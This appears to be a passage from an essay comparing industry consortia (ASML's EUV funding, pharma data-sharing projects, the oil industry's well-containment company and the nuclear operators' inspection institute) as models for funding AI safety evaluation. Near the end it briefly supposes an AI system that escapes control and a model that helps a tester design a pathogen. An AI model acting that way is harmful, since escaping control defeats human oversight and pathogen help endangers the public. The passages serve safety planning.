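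Three companies helped fund ASML's research even though their rivals could buy the resulting machines without contributing. One reason is that ASML had only a few customers large enough to make much difference, so each could see that its own money mattered. The three also received benefits that non-payers did not. All of them got shares, and Intel's purchase contract gave it credits for ordering machines early and in volume. Intel recorded part of its research payments as prepayment for machines, and ASML promised to install enough capacity to meet Intel's expected need for 450 mm machines through 2022. These benefits made paying more attractive than waiting for others to pay.

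Intel also could not easily stop paying. It could end the 450 mm contract early only by paying everything it still owed. ASML did not guarantee results. If ASML abandoned the project because the machines were technically impossible or too few customers wanted them, the two companies would look for another ASML project to fund. If they could not agree on one, Intel would still owe the full €553 million it had committed to 450 mm.

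Intel's share purchase was free to go ahead in September 2012, when the waiting period for US antitrust review ended without the authorities asking either company for more information. But the authorities did not rule that rivals may fund a common supplier in any way they like.

### EUV arrives, but larger wafers do not

ASML shipped its first EUV production system in 2013, but chip makers were not ready to depend on it. That October they postponed major lithography decisions by six to nine months (*Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed*, 2013) and planned to keep the older method as a fallback. ASML was also buying Cymer for about $2.5 billion, and the two companies eventually made the light source powerful enough with the German laser maker TRUMPF. In November 2014, ASML announced that TSMC had ordered two machines and intended to use them in production (ASML, 2014).

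Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products with EUV-made chips in 2019, 22 years after EUV LLC began and two years after the last research payments were due. Nobody can tell whether the programme saved the two years that Intel hoped for, because we don't know how quickly ASML would have progressed without the money. Intel had committed 60 percent of the research funding, but Samsung and TSMC, which had committed 20 percent each, reached volume production before it did.

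The 450 mm project went much worse, although two thirds of Intel's research money was meant for it. *450mm* (Manners, 2014) reports that the three investors no longer wanted the same thing by January 2014. ASML suspended the work because too few customers wanted the machines, though a spokesperson quoted in Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK* insisted that the project was paused, not cancelled. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* mentions reports that Intel and perhaps Samsung were reconsidering because factories for the larger wafers would cost so much. Intel's 450 mm money might go to other projects, according to ASML's annual report, which the Fudzilla article cites.

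The contract had provided for this, and ASML could move its customers' money to research they still wanted. SEMATECH, by contrast, had been left with surplus machines when it changed course. The flexibility was useful to ASML, but it meant that an investor interested mainly in 450 mm wafers was paying for something else.

The three investors had to hold their shares for two and a half years, so all were free to sell from spring 2015, about four years before EUV reached volume production. Apart from large negotiated sales, Intel could sell no more than 4 percent of ASML's shares on the stock market in any six months. The price the investors paid valued ASML at about €17 billion, or $21 billion. Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* has since put its value at more than $400 billion, about 19 times as much. Any investor that held on for even part of that rise would have recovered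 its research money many times over.

### How ASML became the only supplier

ASML was already the only company still developing a complete EUV machine when its customers invested in 2012, so their programme did not create the monopoly, though it put all of the new money into the one remaining supplier. The earlier decision to keep Japanese companies out of EUV LLC probably contributed more to the monopoly. VerWey quotes a former head of the consortium, who wrote that its failure to foresee the government's objections prevented strong competition in EUV.

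That decision was only one cause. Nikon had spent years on a rival technology that used electrons before giving it up in 2005, and Canon had backed X-rays. Japan's government supported EUV research directly, but the country's companies still fell behind. Even with access to the American patents, a second supplier would have had to pay for its own development and share a small market. ASML delivered only 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to the newsletter writer Winston. Competition might have lowered prices or left both suppliers unable to recover their costs.

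Chip makers can now buy EUV machines only from ASML, so a customer that thinks the price is too high cannot go to Nikon instead. VerWey reports a price of about $350 million per machine in 2023, and Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) puts the newest at up to $400 million. These machines can do more than the early ones, so the rise in price does not by itself prove that ASML is exploiting its position.

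A single supplier also gives governments a single place to intervene, even if the supplier and its investors have agreed not to exclude anyone. Meurice promised in 2012 that every chip maker could have the results "with no restrictions", but the Netherlands now blocks sales of ASML's EUV machines to Chinese companies on national security grounds.

Rival chip makers continue to coordinate through ASML. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC started an initiative to double EUV masks from 6 to 12 inches, with a pilot production line due by 2031 (ASML, 2026). Samsung joined, and Intel had been promoting larger masks for more than three years. The companies did not announce a joint research fund like the one in 2012. ASML may no longer need one, since its total sales were €32.7 billion in 2025.

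### Why a safety supplier would be harder to fund this way

Intel, TSMC and Samsung could expect to profit from cheaper or better chips and from their shares in the supplier. Both returns depended on chip makers buying the machines, and a company that wanted to make the most advanced chips eventually had little choice but to buy them. Even so, the supplier needed years of working prototypes and customers that were already planning to buy before it could raise €1.38 billion.

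An AI evaluator funded this way could not count on such customers unless regulators, insurers or AI buyers required its results, so its shares might never be worth much. An interpretability tool would be more like a lithography machine if developers wanted it for their products anyway.

The limits on voting would suit an evaluator, because nobody should trust a test that the tested companies can weaken. They would not be enough if those companies were also the evaluator's only customers, since a developer could threaten to stop buying. ASML's investors had no comparable reason to want a worse machine. Relying on one evaluator would also mean that a faulty test could pass dangerous models from every developer without anyone noticing, whereas chip makers soon notice when an EUV machine fails.

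## Drug companies share early research data and tools

Drug companies have pooled money for research data and tools since the late 1990s, and several of their consortia gave the results to everyone. They did this even though published data is much harder to charge for than ASML's machines, because anyone can copy it. ASML could charge every chip maker that bought a machine, including those that had not helped pay for the research.

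### A genetic map that nobody could own

Two people's DNA differs at roughly one chemical letter in every 1,000. Geneticists call a place where people commonly differ a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP (pronounced "snip"), and use SNPs as landmarks. If people with diabetes have a particular letter at one SNP more often than other people do, a gene that contributes to diabetes may be nearby. *Drug Firms Discuss Linking Up To Pursue Disease-Causing Genes* (Langreth, Waldholz and Moore, 1999) describes how Glaxo Wellcome tried this on a gene already linked to Alzheimer's disease. Its scientists used DNA from 800 patients and found the gene's location in five months, though they had expected to need a year or two.

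Glaxo and several rivals started building their own SNP maps, as did biotechnology companies, some of which planned to patent what they found. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in SNP databases at Genset, a Paris company, according to *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025). Drug companies feared they would have to pay firms like Genset for permission to look for disease genes.

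Drug companies had already faced this problem with gene fragments. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one biotechnology company's collection. Merck responded the next year by giving university researchers an initial $10 million to identify gene fragments and publish them before anyone could claim them. Merck funded this public good alone because it mainly worried that somebody else would own the fragments.

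Scientists from a dozen or more drug companies began discussing a joint SNP map in April 1998. Some of the companies first considered setting up a business to own the map. The group settled on a non-profit that would publish it, partly because their lawyers said publication should avoid antitrust problems. They also planned to let any drug or biotechnology company join later.

The SNP Consortium started in April 1999 with a two-year budget of $44 million. Ten companies, including Bayer, Novartis and Pfizer, committed $3 million each, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, added $14 million. Members could withdraw only if the consortium underperformed. It had no laboratories of its own and hired academic centres under contracts with quarterly targets. If one centre fell behind, the consortium could give its work to another. The consortium described these terms in a summary for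 the US National Institutes of Health (The SNP Consortium, 1999).

The consortium wanted to stop others from patenting SNPs. Publishing a SNP normally does this, because patent offices grant patents only on new things. But the consortium thought that publishing a SNP before knowing its position in the genome would help outsiders patent it, so it kept each SNP secret until a laboratory had mapped it.

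Someone else could discover and claim the same SNP during that delay, so the consortium planned to file provisional patent applications on its new SNPs in batches to record the date of discovery. It would then turn these into full applications, and convert those into statutory invention registrations when the SNPs were ready for release. These US registrations counted against other people's later patent applications but gave their owner no right to stop anyone from using the invention. If the consortium filed on a SNP in July and published it in December, a biotechnology company that discovered and claimed the same SNP in September would be too late to patent it.

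The members had agreed to share the landmarks but compete over what they found with them, so a company that used the map to find a disease gene could still patent the gene.

Members got no early access, so Merck, which had dropped out of the talks, received the map at the same time as the companies that paid for it. Any member could have tried to get the map for free in the same way. If one had refused to sign, the other nine could have covered its $3 million by paying about $333,000 more each. This incentive to free ride should have led several companies to stay out.

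The companies paid partly because the map was cheap. According to Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, a company could contribute a few million dollars or spend tens of millions working alone, and the Wellcome Trust's money made the offer more attractive. A common map was also more useful than a private one. Glaxo's head of genetics doubted that companies would accept one another's maps as valid, and Human Genome News' *Major Drug Firms Create Public SNP Resource* (1999) suggested that a joint map could become a standard for regulators. Free riders did little harm because the members mainly wanted to stop biotechnology companies from controlling the landmarks, and a rival drug company's use of the public map would not restore that control.

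The consortium had promised to identify 300,000 SNPs and map at least 150,000. By November 2000 it had contributed 1,023,950 candidate SNPs to a public map of 1.42 million, according to the International SNP Map Working Group (2001) in *A map of human genome sequence variation*. Laboratories checked 1,585 of the consortium's SNPs in the original DNA samples and found that 95 percent were real. *Openness as infrastructure* gives the final total as 1.8 million SNPs, at a cost of more than $50 million.

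The consortium had help from the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which had released so much new sequence data that the consortium could work much faster than planned, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000). Sturdy writes that by 2005, even the consortium's most confident commercial competitors had conceded that they might as well release their own SNPs.

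Sturdy argues that the large drug companies were defending their privileged position against smaller firms. That seems right about their motives, though scientists everywhere also got a free map. AI developers could unintentionally do something similar. If they jointly funded free evaluations, independent companies that depend on selling evaluations might lose their customers.

### Asking for a protein without revealing a plan

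Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design a better fit if they know the protein's three-dimensional shape. In the early 2000s, several drug companies were separately working out the same shapes, while universities and biotechnology companies were patenting some of them. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) proposed a consortium modelled on the SNP project.

The Structural Genomics Consortium opened in 2003 with $95 million, according to *A conversation with Aled Edwards* (Donner, 2014), an interview with its chief executive. GSK was the only company that contributed money at first. *Creating (and managing) consortia* (Edwards, 2023) reports that public and charitable funders provided about 90 percent of the money, which was meant to last four years.

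The funders gave the consortium a list of proteins and a target of 350 structures by mid-2007, and it solved at least 455. For the next four years it promised 650 and delivered 692. Edwards told Donner that people would lose their jobs if the consortium missed its objectives, and complained that many other partnerships set vague ones. A count of structures is easy to check, which probably helped keep rival companies and public funders satisfied.

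The consortium takes no patents on its results and publishes them for anyone to use. This protects users from later demands for payment. But a company that asks for the structure of a particular protein still reveals something about its research plans, and a rival might guess which disease it is working on.

Perkmann and Schildt (2015) found in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities* that companies could disclose their research problems through the consortium with little harm to their competitive position, and called this "mediated revealing". For example, nine companies and several public funders might each submit a list of proteins, and the consortium's staff would combine the lists. When the staff publish a structure, a competitor may suspect that a member wanted it but can't tell which one.

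This works better with a long list and many members. If only two companies belonged, each could subtract its own requests from the list and see what the other wanted. A pool of three or four frontier developers would have nearly the same problem. A request to test an unusual ability could suggest what a competitor's next model can do, unless governments or outside researchers were also adding requests.

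The consortium later began making chemical probes, which are small molecules that attach to one protein and change how it behaves. Biologists use them to find out what the protein does. Companies had most of the necessary skills, and GSK agreed to help make probes and put them in the public domain. In 2014 Edwards said each probe cost more than $2 million to make. By June 2026, the consortium had developed more than 200 probes with its partners, received over 140 others as donations, and published more than 4,000 protein structures (Structural Genomics Consortium, 2026).

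Novartis and Merck joined GSK in the consortium in 2007, and nine drug companies belonged by 2014. Edwards acknowledged "some truth" in the objection that members were helping competitors who paid nothing. He answered that a dollar given to the consortium buys $10 or more of research, compared with one dollar's worth if a company spends it internally. As the consortium's chief executive, he had an interest in making this case, but the arithmetic fits the early years. If public and charitable funders pay 90 percent of the cost, each company dollar buys $10 of research.

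So the bargain also depended on outside money. According to Edwards, governments asked why they should pay if industry valued the work, and companies asked why they should pay for basic science. He thought the consortium needed both, because many academics would not work with a body funded only by drug companies, and without companies the scientists would tend to slow down and pursue whatever they found fascinating.

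One of the consortium's offshoots comes closer to shared evaluation. Researchers use antibodies to find where a protein sits in a cell, but many of the antibodies on sale do not work properly. Edwards says that testing one costs about $30,000, while only a tenth of the products in suppliers' catalogues bring in $1,500 or more. No supplier would test most of its catalogue at that cost.

The offshoot, YCharOS, tests competing suppliers' antibodies side by side and publishes the results. The suppliers contribute money and a great deal in kind, and they discuss the data in monthly calls. They may use the results in their marketing, which gives a supplier with good products a reason to take part. By early 2023 YCharOS had tested 432 antibodies. At $30,000 each, those tests would have cost about $13 million. The project had raised only about $3.2 million in cash and $1.3 million in kind, so testing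 many products at once seems to have saved a lot of money.

### A foundation between the companies

Drug companies contribute to the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative through a neutral body. The study began in 2004 and follows older people for years, some healthy and some with memory problems. Researchers scan their brains and test their blood and spinal fluid to look for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease. With good biomarkers, researchers could tell sooner whether a drug is slowing Alzheimer's.

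Aisen (2011), in *Q & A*, reports that the US National Institute on Aging paid about two thirds of the study's cost and drug companies paid about one third. *Baseline MRI Predictors of Conversion from MCI to Probable AD* lists competitors such as Eli Lilly, Merck and Pfizer among the contributing companies. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that Congress set up to raise private money for medical research, coordinated their contributions. University scientists ran the study at more than 50 sites, and a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, distributed the data.

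So no company had to give money to a competitor or let a competitor run the study. The public institute was also the largest funder, which made it harder for any one company to steer the work by threatening to leave.

The foundation could make it easy for companies to pay but could not make them continue. The funding statement in *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks* (2026) lists the National Institute on Aging as the study's current funder and describes company contributions as past support. Scientists were still using the data 22 years after the study began.

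### How much is a scientist's year worth?

The European Union organised pooling on a much larger scale through its Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership with the European drug industry's trade association that began in 2008 with a budget of €2 billion. *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*, a review of its first ten years, says that half came from the EU's research budget and the rest from the industry, mostly in kind, as researchers' time, materials and equipment. The programme was to receive more than €5 billion over its life, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for Drug Development*.

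Drug companies proposed a project and described the help they needed. Universities and other outside groups then competed to join. The EU's cash went to these groups, small companies, patient organisations and regulators, but not to the large drug companies. *Models and methods* describes the funding as one-to-one.

Under one-to-one matching, someone has to put a price on the in-kind half. Suppose a company lends a chemist for a year and her salary is €100,000. The company might report her cost as €250,000 by including her laboratory, her equipment and a share of its management. If the public side matches whatever the company reports, the second accounting method raises the public contribution by €150,000.

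Old data and materials are even harder to value. A company may have spent €2 million ten years ago on a collection of compounds that it could now lend out at almost no cost. If the collection is recorded in the accounts at €2 million and the EU adds €2 million in cash, the two sides appear to have paid equally, even though nearly all the new spending is public. Auditors can check salaries and timesheets, but they can't easily tell whether a company would have done the same work anyway.

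In-kind contributions can also be undervalued. Edwards described access to companies' medicinal chemists as "priceless", since few people outside industry can make good chemical probes. SEMATECH avoided some of the argument over how to value such contributions by reimbursing members for the engineers they lent, so members' dues were a real transfer of money.

AI developers would face the same question with computing time. They could value an hour of it at the price they charge customers or at the much lower cost of running the machines when demand is low. A consortium that accepts computing time would do better to choose one valuation method in advance and require each member to contribute partly in cash.

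### Training one model on ten companies' secrets

Drug companies keep records of how millions of compounds behaved in laboratory tests. A model trained on those records can predict how a new compound will behave, which saves some of the cost of making and testing it. Training on more records should improve the predictions. But the records are among a drug company's most valuable secrets, and *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* says that merging private collections is not feasible because of confidentiality and intellectual property.

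MELLODDY, a project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, tried to get the benefit of merging without doing it. Ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a shared model on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds. They used federated learning, in which the data stays with its owners and only changes to the model travel between them. It works roughly as follows:

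1. The companies convert their compounds into the same standard format, each on its own computers.
2. Every company starts with the same model. One part is shared and learns general features of molecules. Each company adds a private part that predicts the results of its own laboratory tests.
3. Each company trains the model on its own data and calculates how the numbers inside the shared part, called parameters, should change.
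4. The companies send those changes to a central server in protected form, and the server combines them.
5. The server returns the improved shared part to everyone, and the companies repeat the training many times.

For example, a parameter might currently equal 0.50. Company A's data suggests raising it by 0.06, company B's suggests lowering it by 0.02, and company C's suggests raising it by 0.05. The average change is 0.03, so the new value is 0.53.

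A common way to hide the individual changes is to add random numbers that add up to zero. If these are 7, −4 and −3, then A sends 7.06, B sends −4.02 and C sends −2.95. Each figure alone reveals little to the server, but together they add up to 0.09, which gives an average change of 0.03. Some risk remains, because someone can occasionally work out from a trained model whether a particular compound was in its training data.

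Secrecy also made the model harder to test. A fair test uses compounds unlike those in the training data, because otherwise the model can score well by remembering near-copies. Researchers would normally compare all the compounds and keep similar ones together in either the training set or the test set. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* points out that MELLODDY's members could not do this, since even knowing that two companies had similar compounds would be sensitive. They needed a sorting rule that each company could apply alone and that would still keep similar compounds together.

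All ten companies got better predictions, but the gains were modest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the gains as "proximity to perfection", the share of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one that the shared model closed. This was 4 percent for sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2 percent for predicting exact values. If a company's own model scored 0.70 out of 1 at sorting, the shared one would score about 0.712. For exact values, a score of 0.35 would become about 0.363.

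The models' ability to give a definite answer at a set level of confidence improved more, by a median of 12 percent. For a chemist working with unfamiliar molecules, that could matter more than a slightly better average score.

The members already had about 260 million measurements each on average, so perhaps they had little left to gain. Federated learning also doesn't correct for differences in how companies run the same test. Others have still pursued the idea. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Eli Lilly lets companies use some of its models if they allow Lilly to train those models on their data. Five companies are running a pilot for antibodies and other biological drugs. These arrangements can exclude free riders by withholding the model from companies that contribute no data.

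### More data, but more medicines?

The organisers of these consortia mostly counted their outputs, such as a million SNPs or 4,000 protein structures. These are real achievements, but patients benefit only if someone turns the information into a treatment, which can take well over a decade. Some months before the SNP Consortium started, a science executive at SmithKline predicted that SNP maps and similar data would start to affect new medicines within three to five years. A senior researcher at Roche was more cautious, telling Langreth and colleagues in 1999 that the potential applications were "all on paper".

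The Structural Genomics Consortium makes the most direct claim about medicines. Edwards says that research using its probes led to more than 50 clinical trials and late-stage preclinical programmes. This is the consortium's own count, and it combines drugs already in human trials with drugs that are not. Many of these drugs will fail, and the count does not show how many of the trials and programmes would have started without the probes.

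RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* found that investors valued the consortium's reliable results and its willingness to explore risky areas. But the consortium commissioned the study, which drew heavily on the opinions of people involved. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* says the evaluation was meant partly to separate the consortium's outputs from their later outcomes and impacts. The paper's figures for 2013 are outputs, such as 1,195 protein structures and 17 chemical probes and compound tools.

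There is better evidence that protein structures in general help produce drugs. *Impact of structural biology and the protein data bank* examined cancer drugs that US regulators approved from 2019 to 2023. It judged that, of the drugs that block enzymes called kinases, 14 definitely came from research guided by protein structures, 7 probably did and 3 possibly did.

However, many laboratories publish protein structures, and drug companies also solve their own. Edwards himself conceded that the companies' scientists could tackle any structure without help. The approvals are therefore stronger evidence for the value of publishing structures than for the value of the consortium that published some of them.

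Patents would not help settle this. Branstetter and Sakakibara used them to measure the success of Japanese consortia, but a consortium that refuses to patent anything would score zero. A more informative study would compare proteins that received a free probe with similar proteins that did not, and count the drugs for each group that eventually reached patients. That comparison could still mislead, because members request probes for proteins they already find promising.

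A safety consortium would face the same doubt. It could report how many evaluations it had built and how many developers had used them without anyone knowing whether it had prevented an accident. It could at least record how often a result led a developer to change a model or delay its release.

### Where the companies stopped sharing

Drug companies were most willing to share data and tools that came before any particular drug. Edwards's slides put the boundary just after the chemical probe. Anyone may use a probe, but a company that develops one into an early series of drug compounds can seek patents. Without patents, competitors could copy a successful drug and avoid paying for the trials.

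Companies often refuse to share even failed compounds because they regard their collections as valuable assets, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. A failed compound might still work against another disease. Knowing that it failed can also help a competitor avoid an expensive mistake, which benefits research as a whole but hurts the company that paid for the failed work.

Drug companies have sometimes made an exception for safety data. In eTRANSAFE, another project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, companies shared information from more than 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. Every company loses money when one of its drugs turns out to be toxic late in development, and few expect to win customers by knowing more about toxicity than their rivals.

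AI developers might likewise be more willing to share records of how their models failed than the methods they used to build them. But some of those records would be dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help someone else design one. Developers therefore could not put everything in the public domain as the SNP Consortium did. They would have to decide who could see the records and who would pay to keep them secure.

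## Oil and nuclear companies build shared safety bodies after accidents

Oil and nuclear companies had a stronger reason than drug companies to cooperate on safety, because an accident at one company could stop all the others from operating. After a serious accident in each industry, rival oil companies jointly paid for equipment to stop deep-sea leaks, and nuclear operators set up and jointly funded an institute to inspect one another's plants.

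On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while being drilled from the Deepwater Horizon rig. The accident killed 11 workers and released more than 200 million gallons of oil (Banerjee, 2011, *First deep water drilling permit issued*). BP needed 12 weeks to cap the well. The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the accident for the federal government, found that neither the industry nor the government had invested enough in ways to contain such a blowout. After the blowout, the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf, even by companies that had no connection to Macondo.

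### Four rivals pay for a cap

On July 21, 2010, six days after BP capped the well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a shared containment system. Each would put up 25 percent of the initial investment in a new company (McNulty, *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit*, 2010). They wanted equipment that could start moving within 24 hours, work in 10,000 feet of water and capture 100,000 barrels of oil a day (ConocoPhillips, *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*, 2010).

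The four companies also wanted to resume drilling. Oilfield Technology's *Oil and gas consortium developing well blowout response measures* (2010) noted that the government would lift the drilling suspension early only if companies could give assurances about containment.

They called the non-profit the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC). BP, which the founders had left out, announced in September that it intended to join and would make its underwater containment equipment available to every operator in the Gulf (BP, 2010). The industry could use this equipment while the founders built a better system.

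MWCC had an interim system ready on February 17, 2011. Its most important part was a capping stack, an assembly that fits on top of a damaged well and either shuts off the oil or diverts it to ships. Massey (2011), in *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”*, told Congress that the system could handle 60,000 barrels a day in up to 8,000 feet of water, 3,000 feet deeper than Macondo. Massey, an ExxonMobil engineer on loan to MWCC as its chief executive, expected the system to reach the original targets in 2012. ExxonMobil now reports a capacity of 100,000 barrels a day and says MWCC keeps the equipment at two onshore bases.

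By April 2011 MWCC had ten members, which had drilled about 70 percent of the Gulf's deepwater wells between 2007 and 2009. According to Guillory (2010), members paid proportional shares of the development and operating costs, and a board of members directed the full-time managers. If ten members split $1 billion equally, each would pay $100 million, so the founders had a good financial reason to welcome more members.

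Companies outside MWCC could buy access for one well at a time. MWCC planned to base each company's fee on how much it drilled in the Gulf. A small company could therefore use the system without paying for a tenth of it, whereas SEMATECH's $1 million minimum had kept small chip makers out.

Smaller companies still worried about the cost and terms of access, and many turned to Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor that had helped contain the Macondo spill. Helix offered less capacity at a lower price. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Cooperative Containment Groups* listed 13 members of the Helix group, including Noble Energy and Murphy Oil.

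### Drilling permits depend on the equipment

The government lifted the suspension on October 12, 2010, but companies still could not start new deepwater wells. In November the offshore regulator announced in BSEE's *NTL 2010-N10* (2010) that it would evaluate each operator's resources for containing a blowout. The Interior Department said operators had to show that they had access to containment equipment and could deploy it.

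On February 28, 2011, the regulator, then called the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), approved the first deepwater permit under the new standards. The permit went to Noble Energy, which had contracted to use Helix's capping stack (BOEMRE, 2011). By March 25, BOEMRE had approved six permits. BP later got its first permit under those standards by contracting with MWCC. By then BSEE, which had taken over as the safety regulator, had approved 165 permits for 46 wells that needed underwater containment.

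BSEE (2016) made containment a permanent regulatory requirement. According to the text published by FindLaw, a company must describe its containment capabilities and get them approved before receiving a drilling permit. It must also tell the regulator if the approved equipment goes out of service.

The permit rule makes paying worthwhile even for a company that thinks a blowout is very unlikely. Suppose access to a capping stack costs $10 million for one well. The company puts the chance of a blowout at 1 in 1,000 and expects the equipment to save it $5 billion if one happens. Its average saving is $5 million, less than the price of access, so it would rather not pay. But if the well would earn $100 million and the regulator won't issue a permit without access, the company is better off paying the $10 million than giving up the well.

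The permit rule largely solves the free-rider problem without forcing companies into one consortium. A company could satisfy the regulator through MWCC, through Helix or with its own equipment. MWCC therefore had a competitor, and its four founders could not use the rule to decide who could drill.

The rule does less to improve the equipment. The Oil Spill Commission noted that both systems were designed for another accident like Macondo. Neither could have contained the 1979 Ixtoc spill in the Gulf, where the rig collapsed on top of the well. Both systems were also limited to water 10,000 feet deep, and companies could already drill in deeper water.

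The commission feared that MWCC would be neglected like the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which the industry created after the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill. Companies had promised that body significant money for research, then forgot the promise as memories of the spill faded. The later regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to test a capping stack's critical parts every quarter and pressure-test them about twice a year in front of an independent witness. These tests would catch a broken cap, but a company can pass them for decades without improving on its 2011 technology.

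A cap also helps only after a well has blown out. When the founders announced their plan, Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, called it a positive step but urged them to invest more in preventing blowouts, according to Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010). For AI developers, the equivalent of a cap might be a shared team that helps shut down a dangerous system after it escapes control, while evaluations are closer to prevention.

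### Nuclear operators inspect one another

Nuclear operators had concentrated on prevention. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards as well as follow stricter government rules. That December, the operators created the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

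In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that nuclear operators regulated themselves with surprising success after Three Mile Island because each depended on the others to avoid another accident. Officials told him that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

Utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. That paid for about 400 employees, including some 60 on long-term loan from utilities. INPO matches industry salaries, which helps it hire people who know as much as the operators they inspect. Government agencies often cannot afford to match those salaries.

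As of 2011, INPO inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, watching how people worked and how operators handled simulated emergencies. After a week of writing and internal review, the team might spend another week going over the results with INPO's president.

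INPO discourages inspectors from working through a checklist, because a plant can meet every item and still have a culture in which nobody reports problems. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name. It now also tracks operating data between visits, and a company can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

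INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. It reveals the grades once a year at a private meeting attended only by its president and the utilities' chief executives, of whom there were 26 in 2011. About 40 percent of sites were getting a 1, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone at the conference and did not name the others.

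The meeting makes it hard for a chief executive to leave nuclear safety to subordinates. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The other executives can also lend experienced staff to a struggling plant.

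Owners of nuclear plants insure them against damage, decontamination costs and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charges less for sites that INPO rates highly. The companies NEIL insures also own it, so a loss at one plant costs all of them. A utility that left INPO would have to prove to NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else. By 2011 none had tried, and the Oil Spill Commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping the coverage of any that did.

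### Peach Bottom

Rees used the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to show how INPO gained its authority. In his account, which the Oil Spill Commission retold, INPO's concerns prompted the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close the plant. A letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, gives a less flattering order of events. The president of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

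INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's top executives. It returned early, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate then met the executives privately and wrote to them repeatedly. In October 1986, INPO improved the rating to 4.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the control room more professional, told the NRC after trying without success to tell the company's managers. According to the Oil Spill Commission, a grade of 5 triggered a shutdown by 2011, but in the 1980s Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after receiving one.

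INPO was more effective after the shutdown. It formed a panel of five industry advisers at the company's request, but the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board of directors that the plan would probably not produce lasting change. INPO inspected the plant again in September and returned its rating to 5.

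In December the company at first refused to let INPO see records of its internal investigation, but Pate insisted. The records included reports that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote to the board that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior managers and complained that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), an advocacy group.

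Private grades, peer pressure and insurance had all failed for more than two years, even though the insurer, NEIL, had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company's plants. The executives gave way only after the regulator had closed the plant and INPO had gone directly to the board. INPO's criticism still helped establish that the trouble started at headquarters. Without it, the company might have replaced a few operators and reopened the plant.

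### Whether INPO made plants safer

American nuclear plants became safer. By 2011 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year than in the 1980s, and the Oil Spill Commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their earlier level. The country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

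It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. The government also added rules and enforced them more strictly after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with similar companies that stayed out. Operators would also have learned from experience. A 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study cited by Camacho found that INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns and let plants run at full power for longer, but it relied on a model of INPO's effects.

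The study helps explain why utilities kept paying. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At the 2010 budget, a reactor would recoup its share of INPO's costs by avoiding about one such shutdown every ten years. INPO's founders pooled money for safety, but fewer shutdowns also gave them more electricity to sell. An AI evaluation that only delays a product would not give its developer a similar financial return.

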